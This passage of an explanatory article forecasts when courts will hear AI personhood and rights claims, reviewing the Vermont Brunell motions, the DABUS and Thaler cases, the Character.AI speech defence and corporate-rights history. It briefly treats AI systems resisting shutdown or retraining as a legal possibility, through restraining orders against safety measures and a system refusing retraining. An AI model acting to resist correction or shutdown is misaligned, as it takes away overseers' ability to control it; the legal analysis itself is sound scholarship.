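# Forecasting when legal personhood or rights claims for AI systems will be litigated

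## What would count as a court case about an AI's rights?

Legal personhood is the status that allows an entity to hold rights and duties under the law. Human beings have it, as do companies, governments and, in a few countries, rivers and temples, but AI systems do not. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) surveyed the law on accidents, copyright and AI safety and found that every jurisdiction that had ruled on the question classed AI systems as objects, alongside cars and dogs. In 2026 a man in Vermont nonetheless asked a court to protect entities he believed he had found inside a chatbot, and traders bet on whether an AI agent would sue a human being by the end of February. Predicting when such claims will be litigated first requires a definition, because "a court case about an AI's rights" could mean anything from a form one person files in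 an afternoon to a supreme court judgment.

### Persons in law

A legal person is usually defined as a subject of legal rights and duties. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) takes this definition from the American jurist John Chipman Gray and adds that the rights and duties vary with the nature of the entity, though they normally include the right to own property and the capacity to sue and be sued.

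Most legal systems recognise two kinds of person (Chesterman, *From Slaves to Synths?*, 2026). A natural person is a human being, who has that status simply by being human. A juridical person is a non-human entity, most often a company, to which the law gives certain rights and duties for practical reasons. A juridical person's rights are less secure. According to Alexander and colleagues, the law recognises natural persons, who exist whether or not a legislature has acted, but it creates juridical persons and can therefore unmake them. A court can dissolve a company, or disregard its separate existence to make the people behind it pay, but it cannot remove a human being's right to life or freedom from slavery just because the right has stopped being useful.

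The rights and duties that come with legal personhood differ widely between a child, a company and a ship. A child is a natural person with basic rights from birth, but generally cannot conduct a lawsuit alone. A company can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name, and in the United States it has some constitutional rights, but it cannot vote or marry. Chopra and White, writing about the legal status of artificial agents, point out that both children and companies may have to act through others. An entity can therefore be a legal person even if it needs a human to speak for it in court.

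Lawsuits against ships are harder to classify. When a ship does damage and its owner is abroad or unknown, maritime law lets the injured party sue the vessel itself, in an action *in rem* ("against a thing"). The court can arrest the ship and, if nobody comes forward to pay, sell it. Solum cites the practice as a case of an object with legal duties, and notes that a court can even find the ship "guilty". *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a model for AI agents that keep running after their owners die: a court could seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software. Alexander and colleagues instead read the action as a way to reach absent owners. In their view it gives the ship no standing of its own, just as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) did not make the casks persons. Their reading seems stronger, since a ship cannot sue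 anybody. A lawsuit of this form against an AI system would therefore be weak evidence that a court regarded the system as a person.

A related disagreement is whether a court can grant rights one at a time. Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to separate the rights and duties that make up personhood, so that an AI agent could sign contracts and bear penalties without anyone having to decide whether it is conscious. Alexander and colleagues quote a New York judge, Barbara Jaffe, who wrote in a 2015 case about chimpanzees that the law sorts entities in an "all-or-nothing" fashion. Both descriptions can be true, because an entity either can or cannot hold rights, and those that can hold very different sets of them. But a judge who thinks as Jaffe did may see a request for one small right as a request for the whole status, and is likely to be more reluctant to grant it.

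### Standing, next friends and habeas corpus

Most attempts to sue for a non-human fail before a judge considers whether the non-human has rights. The usual obstacle is standing, the requirement that whoever sues has a legally recognised injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. An AI system that the law treats as an object has no such injury, and a human who sues to protect it faces another obstacle, because American courts generally refuse to let one party assert another's rights.

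A next friend is a person whom a court allows to sue for someone who cannot do so alone. A typical example is a parent suing for an injured child. The parent signs the papers, but the claim belongs to the child. Courts set conditions on who may act as a next friend. They have also sometimes provided representation for things that are not human. Solum recounts an Indian case from the 1920s in which an appellate court appointed counsel for a family idol in a dispute over its custody.

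Habeas corpus is a court procedure that lets a confined person, or someone acting for them, challenge the confinement. The judge requires the jailer to justify it and orders release if the jailer cannot. The procedure interests advocates for beings that cannot sue because an outsider can file. Alexander and colleagues list habeas corpus among the basic rights that humans have as natural persons and that an AI system might gain if the law recognised it as one. It is unclear what release would mean for software on a company's servers.

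### Direct and indirect claims

A direct claim is a case that someone files in an AI system's name, or on its behalf, to protect interests that the filer says are the system's own. For example, if a company announced that it would delete an old chatbot, a law professor might petition a court as the chatbot's next friend, arguing that deletion would wrong the chatbot. In an indirect claim, a company or user asserts its own right in a way that would shield an AI system or its output. For example, if a state ordered the same company to end every chatbot conversation after an hour, the company might sue, arguing that the order violates its own freedom of speech. A win would let the chatbot continue conversations past the hour, but the court would not have decided whether the chatbot has rights.

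Indirect claims have already reached the courts. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describes how Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, tried to have a lawsuit over a fourteen-year-old's suicide dismissed, arguing in part that the chatbot's words were speech its users had a constitutional right to receive. Judge Anne Conway did not accept the argument in May 2025. The right to hear speech belongs to the listener, and Solum noted in 1992 that one can defend free speech for AIs by its value to human listeners without assuming anything about the AIs' moral status. The Institute for Family Studies' policy brief *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* therefore overstates the logic when it describes this type of defence as implying "something very close to AI personhood". The practical effect may be much the same, however, and a forecaster who counts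 indirect claims will arrive at an earlier date than one who leaves them out.

A great deal of litigation about AI belongs in neither category. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech, new lawsuit alleges* describes a suit over human interests, which nonprofit groups filed in November 2026 against Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and other developers. The groups allege that the developers knowingly built technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity.

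### What a forecaster could mean

At least six events could count as "a court case about an AI's rights", ranging roughly from the easiest to bring about to the most consequential.

| Event | What it takes | Who controls the date |
|---|---|---|
| Any filing | Someone submits court papers that present an AI system as the party with a claim | Anyone, including a person with no lawyer |
| A lawyers' petition | Lawyers bring a prepared case for an AI system's own interests | Advocates and whoever pays them |
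| A reasoned ruling | A judge decides, with reasons, whether the system can be a legal person; a loss counts | A judge who does not dispose of the case on narrower grounds |
| A top-court ruling | A country's highest court decides the point | Often the court itself, which may choose its cases |
| Recognition (a win) | A court or legislature accepts that the system itself holds at least one right | Judges or lawmakers |
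| An order restraining a safety measure | A judge forbids someone to shut down, retrain or otherwise control a system | A judge, sometimes within days |

Someone has already gone to court over alleged harm to AI entities. On 4 March 2026 Seth Brunell, who is not a lawyer, filed three emergency motions to stop OpenAI from altering the language model behind its chatbot. According to the order in Vermont Superior Court's *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026), Brunell said the changes would harm or destroy four entities he had identified in the software, named Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember. Judge Daniel Richardson denied the motions the same day. He listed Brunell's presumptions, including that the entities were autonomous and had free will, and that their rights would override OpenAI's control of its own software. He did not decide those questions, because Brunell had no standing to bring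 claims on the entities' behalf. Any loss of Brunell's own appeared to be financial, which is not normally grounds for an emergency order. Richardson left open the possibility of a hearing once Brunell had formally served the papers on OpenAI.

The Vermont case counts as a filing and a direct claim. It was not a lawyers' petition, and the March order was not a reasoned ruling on personhood, since the judge did not need to decide that question.

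Betting markets show most clearly how much depends on the definition. Struct's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28* reproduces the terms of a question on Polymarket, where traders buy shares that pay a dollar if an event occurs. The question was whether an AI agent associated with Moltbook, a social network for such agents, would assert claims against a human in a lawsuit filed in an American court by 28 February 2026. A filing would count even if a human submitted it on the agent's behalf and a judge later dismissed it for lack of standing. Trading reached about $663,000, and the latest listed trades priced "Yes" at 99.9 cents, which means traders considered that outcome nearly certain. Brunell's motions would not have counted, because they came four days late, named a company as defendant, and had no apparent connection with Moltbook. Yet they were at least as serious a test of whether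 courts will consider an AI system's interests as anything the market required.

A reasoned ruling takes longer because a judge can end a case without one in many ways, starting with a finding that the plaintiff lacks standing. A ruling from a top court can take even longer, and may never come. *The Final Word?* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the US Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on 2 March 2026. Stephen Thaler had spent years seeking copyright for an image that he says his AI system created autonomously. The refusal left the lower courts' rulings against him in place, without a ruling from the justices.

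Recognition could come before these rulings and need not involve a court. Chesterman argues that most legal systems could already grant AI systems some form of personality, that none is obliged to, and that all should refrain for now. A legislature could, for example, grant recognition without any litigation by passing a statute next year that lets a certain type of AI agent own property.

A court could also temporarily block a safety measure, such as a shutdown, years before any AI system wins a right of its own, so a forecast of one date is little help in predicting the other. Under the Vermont rules, a judge may grant a temporary restraining order before the other side has been able to respond if the applicant faces immediate and irreparable harm. The judge also weighs the harm to other parties, the applicant's likelihood of success and the public interest. Personhood is not a separate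 factor, but in a direct claim it would affect the likelihood of success, because the applicant would have to show that the AI system probably has a right to protect. A company or user suing on its own contract or its own constitutional right would not have to show this.

### From Solum's thought experiments to the present split

In 1992, Solum called the question of AI personhood "only theoretical". He credited the legal scholar Christopher Stone with raising it in a footnote to a 1972 article on whether trees should have standing. Solum turned the question into two imaginary cases.

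In the first, a program helps a human trustee manage trusts, which are property that one party looks after for another's benefit. The program becomes better at investing than the human, clients begin to instruct the trustee to follow its advice, and eventually one client names the program itself as trustee. Solum considered two main objections. A program could not compensate anyone or be punished if it failed in its duties, and it might lack the judgment to handle something unforeseen, such as a lawsuit. He thought a sufficiently capable AI could overcome the second objection, and he was willing to consider a limited role for less capable ones, provided the trust could still be managed when problems arose.

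The other case is a model of a direct claim. An AI system says that nobody can own it because the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution abolished slavery, and a lawyer files a civil rights action on its behalf against its owner. Here Solum set aside any benefit to humans and asked whether the system deserved the right for its own sake. He considered the objections that only humans can have such rights, that an AI lacks something essential such as consciousness or feelings, and that anything humans make can only ever be their property. He also remarked that a program that demanded its emancipation would be easy to write, so the demand alone would prove very little.

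The later literature has largely divided along the same line, between pragmatic and moral grounds for personhood, which Chesterman calls instrumental and inherent. On the pragmatic ground, personhood is worth granting if it solves a problem for everyone else, above all whom to hold responsible when an autonomous system does harm. The European Parliament had this in mind in 2017 when it suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause. *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste, 2026) reports that some legal scholars think it may soon be necessary to sue the AI itself as well as the company that made it. Such a suit would raise the question of personhood even if nobody in it was asking for AI rights.

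The main objections to the pragmatic case are also pragmatic. Chesterman writes that if a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could argue that the car should pay damages, which would be an empty formality if the car owned nothing. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank develops a version of this objection in an abstract posted on Solum's Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner could divide a risky business among many of them, each with very little money to lose. Many would also run on the same underlying model, so a single defect could make them all cause harm at once. Governments have so far sided with the sceptics. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) finds that the European Union, the United States and China all prefer to regulate the people and organisations behind AI systems.

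On the moral ground, an AI system should have rights if it is the kind of being that deserves them, whether or not this suits anyone. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) accept that rights would depend on consciousness, but argue that present systems are unlikely to have it, or to have the right kind if they do. They also oppose company-style personhood for AI. Alexander and colleagues are more open to AI rights, though they don't assume that AI systems will have feelings or welfare. They would keep treating today's systems as objects, but argue that doing the same with future, much more human-like systems would create contradictions in the law, and that natural personhood may be the simplest solution for some of them. They reject company-style status as a compromise because a right that a legislature grants for convenience never becomes one that it is bound to respect.

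In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) predicts that the argument will soon move beyond academic journals, with a substantial push for AI personhood from individuals, companies and AI systems themselves. These groups would not necessarily want the same thing. A company seeking limited liability has good reason to go to a legislature, where it can ask for a new type of entity on terms it likes. Someone who believes that a particular chatbot is about to die has no time to wait for legislation and will go to a judge.

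## What have courts said about AI systems so far?

Most people who have brought AI systems before a judge wanted something for themselves, such as a patent, a copyright or a way to avoid paying damages. The most persistent is Stephen Thaler, the computer scientist whose copyright case ended at the US Supreme Court in March 2026. Since 2018 he has asked patent offices, copyright officials and courts around the world to accept a machine as an inventor or author. He has lost almost everywhere, but nearly all of the rulings depended on what a particular statute means by "inventor" or "author", not on whether an AI system can be a legal person.

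### The DABUS patent applications

In October and November 2018, Thaler applied to the British and European patent offices for patents on two inventions, a food container with a fractal surface and a flashing light meant to attract attention. He named the inventor as DABUS, an AI system he had built. The name stands for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience, but his case did not depend on DABUS being sentient. He argued that the patents should go to him because he owned the machine. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, led the campaign as a set of test cases, seeking patents on the same two inventions in one country after another.

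| Where | Application | Main decisions | Outcome and ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | October and November 2018 | Supreme Court, 20 December 2023 | Loss: the Patents Act 1977 requires a human inventor |
| European Patent Office | October and November 2018 | Legal Board of Appeal, 21 December 2021 | Loss: the European Patent Convention requires an inventor with legal capacity |
| United States | July 2019 | Federal Circuit, 5 August 2022 | Loss: the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", meaning a human being |
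| Australia | September 2019 | Federal Court, 30 July 2021; Full Court, 13 April 2022 | Win, then loss on appeal: the Patents Act 1990 requires a human inventor |
| South Africa | September 2019 | Patent office registration, July 2021 | Success, after a check of the paperwork only |

The American ruling, *Thaler v. Vidal*, is the clearest example of a court avoiding the larger question. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, acknowledged that the case might seem to require an inquiry into the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems. It found this unnecessary because the statute defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. A Quartz article on AI and constitutional rights points out that such rulings are narrower than they appear, since Congress could change the statutes.

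The UK Supreme Court also confined itself to the statute, and said it was not deciding whether the law should allow patents on inventions that machines make autonomously. It remarked that DABUS was not a person of any kind, but Thaler had not argued that it was. One judge in the court below, Lord Justice Birss, would have let the applications proceed because Thaler had honestly stated who he believed the inventor was, but Birss also agreed that an inventor in law must be a person.

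The European Patent Office came closest to basing its decision on personhood. Its appeal board required an inventor to have legal capacity, which an AI system might have if a statute made it a legal person. American law would still exclude the system because it requires inventors to be human. That rule also excludes companies, although they are legal persons with many other rights. Failing to qualify as an inventor is therefore poor evidence that an entity cannot be a legal person.

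Thaler briefly won in Australia, but even that ruling would have given DABUS no rights. Justice Jonathan Beach reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "computer" or "dishwasher", and can describe a thing or a person. He also thought this reading would encourage innovation. But he said that a non-human inventor could neither apply for a patent nor own one. Five judges of the Full Court reversed him less than nine months later, and the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal in November 2022.

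South Africa's registration is even weaker evidence. Its patent office checks only whether an application meets the formal requirements. No judge considered whether DABUS could be an inventor, and the office gave no reasons that a court elsewhere could adopt.

### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

The copyright case began on 19 May 2019, when Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), he listed the "Creativity Machine" as the author and himself as the owner. Schneider identifies the machine as DABUS. The Copyright Office refused because no human had created the work, and refused again both times Thaler asked it to reconsider. Thaler sued the Office in 2022. He first lost in court on 18 August 2023, when Judge Beryl Howell ruled for the Office, according to the *Thaler Appellants Opening Brief* (2024).

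The appeals court affirmed on 18 March 2025. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett, writing for the court, looked at how the statute uses the word. Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so the author must be able to own property. It usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and certain rights pass to a widow, widower or children. An owner must sign a document to transfer a copyright, and joint authors must intend to combine their work. The Act also refers to authors' nationality and domicile. It treats the machines it mentions as tools that have owners and need repair.

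Millett argued that the provisions make sense together only if authors are human, though she treated none of them as decisive on its own. An author need not have children, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books when the law barred them from owning the copyrights. The history also supported this reading. The Copyright Office had adopted an explicit human-authorship rule in 1973, three years before Congress passed the Act, and a commission that Congress set up to study the matter compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter.

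Thaler's most interesting reply was that companies are not human either, yet the Act lets an employer count as the author of what its staff produce. Millett answered that under the Act the employer is only "considered" the author. In her reading, a human creates the work and the law then transfers the author's position to the company. Her answer works for copyright, but it depends on one word in one statute, so it would be little help to a judge deciding whether an AI system could hold some other right.

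The court did describe what AI is when it discussed joint authorship. Millett wrote that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything". Nobody had presented evidence on the subject, and the sentence supports one clue out of seven, but a defendant in a direct claim would probably quote it. Elsewhere she was more cautious, allowing that people might one day build creative non-humans that respond to economic incentives. She mentioned the android Data from *Star Trek* and left such cases to Congress and the Copyright Office. She also declined to decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, because the statute resolved the case.

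Thaler had designed the case to prevent another kind of narrow ruling, one based on how much he had contributed to the picture. He removed that dispute by telling the Copyright Office that the picture lacked traditional human authorship. When he later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, the courts held that he had waived that argument. Lawyers preparing a petition for an AI system could remove side issues in the same way, but the result suggests that this might not be enough, since the judges reached the question Thaler wanted and still answered it from the text of the Copyright Act.

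On 12 May 2025 the D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case before all its judges, none of whom had asked for a vote. Almost seven years after the application, Abbott asked the Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* whether a work made by an AI system without a direct, traditional contribution from a human author could be copyrighted. The question concerned copyright in the picture, so the justices could have answered yes without granting the AI system any rights. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that Thaler petitioned in October 2025, that the government's chief Supreme Court lawyer urged the justices to refuse the case, and that people on both sides of the authorship debate wanted them to take it. The justices refused without comment, as Bomboy (2026) notes in *Supreme Court denies artificial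 intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

Indirect claims have mostly arisen from deaths. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The defendants, who included Google and Character.AI's operator, Character Technologies, asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim.

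The defendants argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. This defence raised two questions, which Judge Anne Conway answered separately in her order of 21 May 2025. She agreed with the defendants on the first, ruling that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights. Courts usually bar a party from asserting someone else's rights, but they make an exception for businesses whose customers would lose access to something. Conway compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to argue that a drinking-age law discriminated against young men.

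The defendants also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and Conway said she was "not prepared" to agree "at this stage". They had compared the chatbot to characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection, without explaining why the comparison held. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought the chatbot's output seemed closer to that case than to one in which a human had chosen the message.

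Conway did not rule that chatbot output can never be speech, and the defendants could have raised the argument again once the facts were in evidence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that she had rejected the First Amendment argument, but the same outlet's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* more accurately called her decision a "punt".

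In a footnote to the order's passage on users' rights, Conway also wrote that Character.AI, being a chatbot, is not a "person" and so is not protected by the Bill of Rights. She cited the Eleventh Circuit's *Miles v. City Council of Augusta, Georgia* (1983), in which the owners of "Blackie the Talking Cat" challenged a city's business licence rules. The appeals court had said in a footnote that Blackie was not a person, and that even if he had a right to free speech, his owners did not need to assert it for him because he could speak for himself.

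On Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls Conway's footnote a "strawman" because nobody in the case had claimed rights for the chatbot. That is correct, and it greatly reduces the footnote's legal weight, since remarks unnecessary to deciding a case do not bind later courts. A trial judge's rulings do not bind other judges anyway. The footnote is still useful to a forecaster because it shows that, seven months after Garcia filed her suit, a federal judge stated in writing, without being asked, that a chatbot is not a person.

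Conway's ruling on product liability may matter more in practice. Character Technologies argued that it provided a service, which would have defeated claims that depend on a defective product. Conway held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. This treats the chatbot as something its manufacturer is responsible for, and Conway did not need to discuss the nature of the chatbot itself to reach that result.

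Goldman thought the speech ruling was plainly wrong, since speech consists of words strung together, and that the only real question was who was speaking. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief arguing that the order broke with a long tradition of protecting new media. An appeal might have resolved the matter, but FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit and gave them ninety days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the agreement in principle covered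 several similar lawsuits.

Settlements like these slow the development of the law. A company that fears an unfavourable precedent can pay to avoid one, and grieving parents have little reason to refuse a fair offer just to have a court decide a First Amendment question. Advocates who sued on an AI system's behalf to obtain a ruling would be less willing to settle.

### *Raine* and later cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his suicide coach. OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also pleaded the First Amendment, arguing, according to Schneier,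 that the parents' claims would restrain protected speech.

This plea is less developed than the one in *Garcia*. An answer is a defendant's formal reply to a lawsuit, in which lawyers routinely list every defence they might later want. A judge need not rule on such a defence until one side raises it in a motion or at trial.

OpenAI has faced the same dispute in a suit by a widow who says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University in which her husband died. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has asked a federal court not to let the company rely on the First Amendment. AI companies have also begun to use speech arguments against state laws, as xAI did in Colorado in 2026. With so many cases under way, an appellate court seems much more likely to rule soon on whether chatbot output is speech than on whether a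 chatbot is a person.

### Are speech defences AI rights by another name?

In its *Garcia* brief, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers" and applies to speech whatever its source. The Institute for Family Studies quotes the brief in a report that considers two routes to AI personhood. An advocate could argue that an AI system has the qualities of a person, as animal-rights lawyers have argued for chimpanzees. Or a company could argue that the system's output is the company's own speech, so that the system benefits from the company's rights. The institute considers the second route more straightforward in practice.

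Goldman's objection to the footnote applies to this argument too. Companies have First Amendment rights and the users are human beings, so every right in the case already belonged to Character Technologies, Google or the users. Character Technologies could have dropped its defence or deleted the Daenerys character, and nobody could have complained on the character's behalf. This kind of defence protects a chatbot's output from courts and governments, but it doesn't protect the chatbot from the company that controls it.

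Solum's distinction between the listener's right and the speaker's status was also well established in American law. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask for foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it, because the law violated the recipients' First Amendment rights. The decision did not give foreign governments First Amendment rights, and they still have none.

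The institute is more convincing about where the argument could lead. If an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects words no human chose, it would accept that protected expression can originate in a machine. An advocate for AI rights could then present a machine's own claim to protection as a smaller step than it seems today. Peter Salib, a law professor whose work Quartz describes, argues instead that AI output is not protected speech because nobody expresses themselves when a model produces text. A court that agreed with him would reject the company's argument and make it harder to bring a claim on the machine's behalf.

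A judge could rule either way on Anthropic's First Amendment claim in its dispute with the Pentagon without deciding what kind of thing an AI model is. The claim, as Quartz describes it, is that the government may not force a company to build tools it considers unconscionable. Quartz nevertheless sees a similar opening in the dispute, and writes that the case depends on what kind of thing a model is.

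Schneier argues that companies treat AI output as human speech when they want rights and as the machine's own doing when someone wants to blame them. Google, for example, spent two decades telling American courts that its search results were its own opinion, then answered a defamation suit in Minnesota by saying that its AI Overview had merely summarised the web. Some of this is ordinary litigation, since defendants often plead alternatives. A company can also consistently say that a chatbot's words are both unreliable and protected, because the First Amendment covers much unreliable speech. Schneier's criticism is stronger where a company says that the machine is responsible instead of the company.

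In 2024, Air Canada contested a passenger's refund claim before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's customer-service chatbot had given the passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found this remarkable, held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay. The case is small, but it bears more directly on personhood than most of Thaler's cases, because the tribunal had to decide whether the chatbot, rather than the airline, was responsible. It also shows that the first party to propose legal status for an AI system may be a business trying to avoid liability.

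### Claims made for an AI system's own sake

No one in these cases asked a judge to protect an AI system for its own benefit. The clearest example of such a request is Seth Brunell's case against OpenAI in Vermont. There may be others, since a case that a judge rejects within hours may leave only a line on a local court's docket.

Brunell's motions failed for lack of standing and were much less well prepared than the case Thaler's lawyers built. A better-prepared petition would face a larger body of unfavourable remarks, including Conway's footnote, the UK Supreme Court's comment that DABUS was not a person, and Millett's sentence about machines lacking minds. Its lawyers could fairly answer that the judges made these remarks in passing, in cases where nobody had argued the contrary. They would have more trouble finding a ruling in their favour. The one court that accepted a machine as an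 inventor also said that the machine could not own the patent, and a higher court overturned that decision.

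## How did corporations come to hold rights, and could an AI use the same route?

The history of the corporation contains more rulings in favour of non-humans than AI cases do. American companies began winning constitutional rights in 1809, usually in disputes about money, and they now share many of the rights people have. An AI system could follow them in two ways. A lawyer could cite the corporate cases as precedents for giving the system rights of its own, or a business could put the system in charge of a company and use the rights the company already has. The second route would require much less from a court, and Delaware officials already have a draft bill for it.

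### Two centuries of corporate cases

Corporations could own property and sue in their own names long before they had any constitutional rights. A king or legislature created the legal person by granting a charter. The US Constitution does not mention corporations, so the Supreme Court has had to decide, clause by clause, which constitutional protections apply to them.

| Case | What the litigant wanted | What the Court decided |
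|---|---|---|
| *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809) | To sue Georgia officials in federal court | The bank could sue because its members were citizens of another state |
| *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) | To stop New Hampshire from rewriting the college's charter | The charter was a contract, which the state could not undo |
| *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) | To avoid taxes that fell more heavily on railroads | The railroad won on a narrow point of tax law |
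| *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) | To keep a company's papers from a grand jury | Companies have a right against unreasonable searches, but not against self-incrimination |
| *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) | To offer a film attacking Hillary Clinton on television during the 2008 primaries | The government may not ban independent political spending because the spender is a corporation |
| *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) | To leave some contraceptives out of employees' health insurance | A federal statute on religious freedom protects closely held companies |

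The 1809 case began when Georgia taxed the Savannah branch of the Bank of the United States. The bank refused to pay, and state officials took about $2,000 in silver. The bank wanted to sue them in a federal court, which could hear disputes between citizens of different states. Chief Justice John Marshall held that a corporation was "certainly not a citizen", but he let the bank sue by treating its members, who were citizens of Pennsylvania, as the real parties.

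Judges have reasoned this way ever since. In 1882 Justice Stephen Field, sitting in a lower court, held that the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee covered a railroad, because people should not lose protection for their property when they own it through a corporation. In *Hale*, Justice Henry Brown described a corporation as "an association of individuals under an assumed name". Justice Samuel Alito wrote in *Hobby Lobby* that the purpose of giving corporations rights is to protect the people connected with them, including shareholders, officers and employees.

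Companies also had the money to keep going to court. In 1912, the lawyer Charles Wallace Collins counted 312 Supreme Court decisions in Fourteenth Amendment cases about corporations and 28 in cases about Black Americans, whose rights the amendment was chiefly meant to secure. Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, faced penalties of about $475 million a year if it kept offering insurance without the contraceptives its owners objected to, so years of legal fees were a reasonable expense.

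The railroads' most useful victory came from a court reporter's summary of *Santa Clara* rather than from the ruling itself. California let individuals, but not railroads, deduct mortgages from the taxable value of their property, and the Southern Pacific refused to pay. An earlier test case, against San Mateo County, reached the Supreme Court but ended without a decision after the railroad paid its taxes. In *Santa Clara* the justices ruled for the railroad because the state had wrongly included fences in its assessment, and they did not decide the constitutional question. But the court reporter, Bancroft Davis, added a headnote, the summary above an opinion, which said Chief Justice Morrison Waite had announced before the argument that all the justices believed the equal protection clause applied to corporations. Waite had confirmed the wording when Davis checked it with him, but let Davis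 decide whether to include it, since the Court had avoided the question.

Three years later, Field wrote for the Court that *Santa Clara* had held corporations to be persons under the amendment. Lawyers and historians still argue about whether it had, and in 1906 the Court stated that headnotes are not part of its opinions. By then this made no practical difference, because the later rulings had their own authority. A nonbinding remark can become law if judges repeat it in cases where it affects the outcome. Judge Conway's footnote that a chatbot is not a person could gain authority in the same way, which would disadvantage AI systems.

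Corporations gained some rights without gaining others. Edwin Hale, an officer of a company under antitrust investigation, refused to give a grand jury the company's papers. The Court agreed that the demand was too broad but held that a company cannot withhold evidence on the ground that it might incriminate itself, which is still the law. This history fits Leibo and colleagues' idea of separating the rights that make up personhood better than it fits Judge Jaffe's "all-or-nothing" view. However, each of these companies was already some kind of legal person before it asked for more rights.

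### An entity with nobody behind it

Much of this reasoning fails if there are no people behind the entity. Suppose a lawyer argued that the police had violated a chatbot's rights by searching its stored memory. A judge who followed *Hale* would ask whose privacy the search had invaded and would find the user's or the developer's, both of whom can sue for themselves. The corporate cases therefore support indirect claims like Character.AI's much better than direct ones. In a dispute like Seth Brunell's, where the supposed threat to the AI entities came from OpenAI, a judge looking for a human interest behind the software might find only that of OpenAI, the defendant.

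*Dartmouth College* is a more promising precedent, because the college had no shareholders. Many of its donors were dead, and its trustees had no personal claim to its property. Marshall held that the corporation stood in the donors' place and would distribute their gifts as they would have done themselves, "had they been immortal". An AI agent that kept managing a dead founder's money under written instructions would look somewhat similar, and Leibo and colleagues expect such agents to exist. But Marshall was protecting the wishes of human donors and enforcing a royal charter, which an AI system does not have.

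*Citizens United* depends less on a corporation's members. Justice Anthony Kennedy described corporations as associations of citizens, but he also relied on the public's interest in hearing political speech from any source, as the Court had in a 1978 case involving a Boston bank. Justice Antonin Scalia added that the First Amendment refers to speech, not speakers, which is close to what Character.AI's lawyers argued fifteen years later. A court could extend this reasoning to a machine that nobody owned. Doing so would protect the machine's words but would do little to stop a developer from deleting the system.

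Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that corporations have no consciences, beliefs, feelings, thoughts or desires. An advocate might argue that some AI system does have a few of these. Companies such as the Southern Pacific Railroad never had to make that kind of moral argument, because their claims to rights did not depend on anyone believing they could suffer.

If AI claims follow the corporate pattern, the ones that suit developers will reach the higher courts first. AI companies have commercial reasons to defend their freedom to distribute what their systems produce, but hardly any reason to establish that a system may refuse retraining.

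### A company with no members

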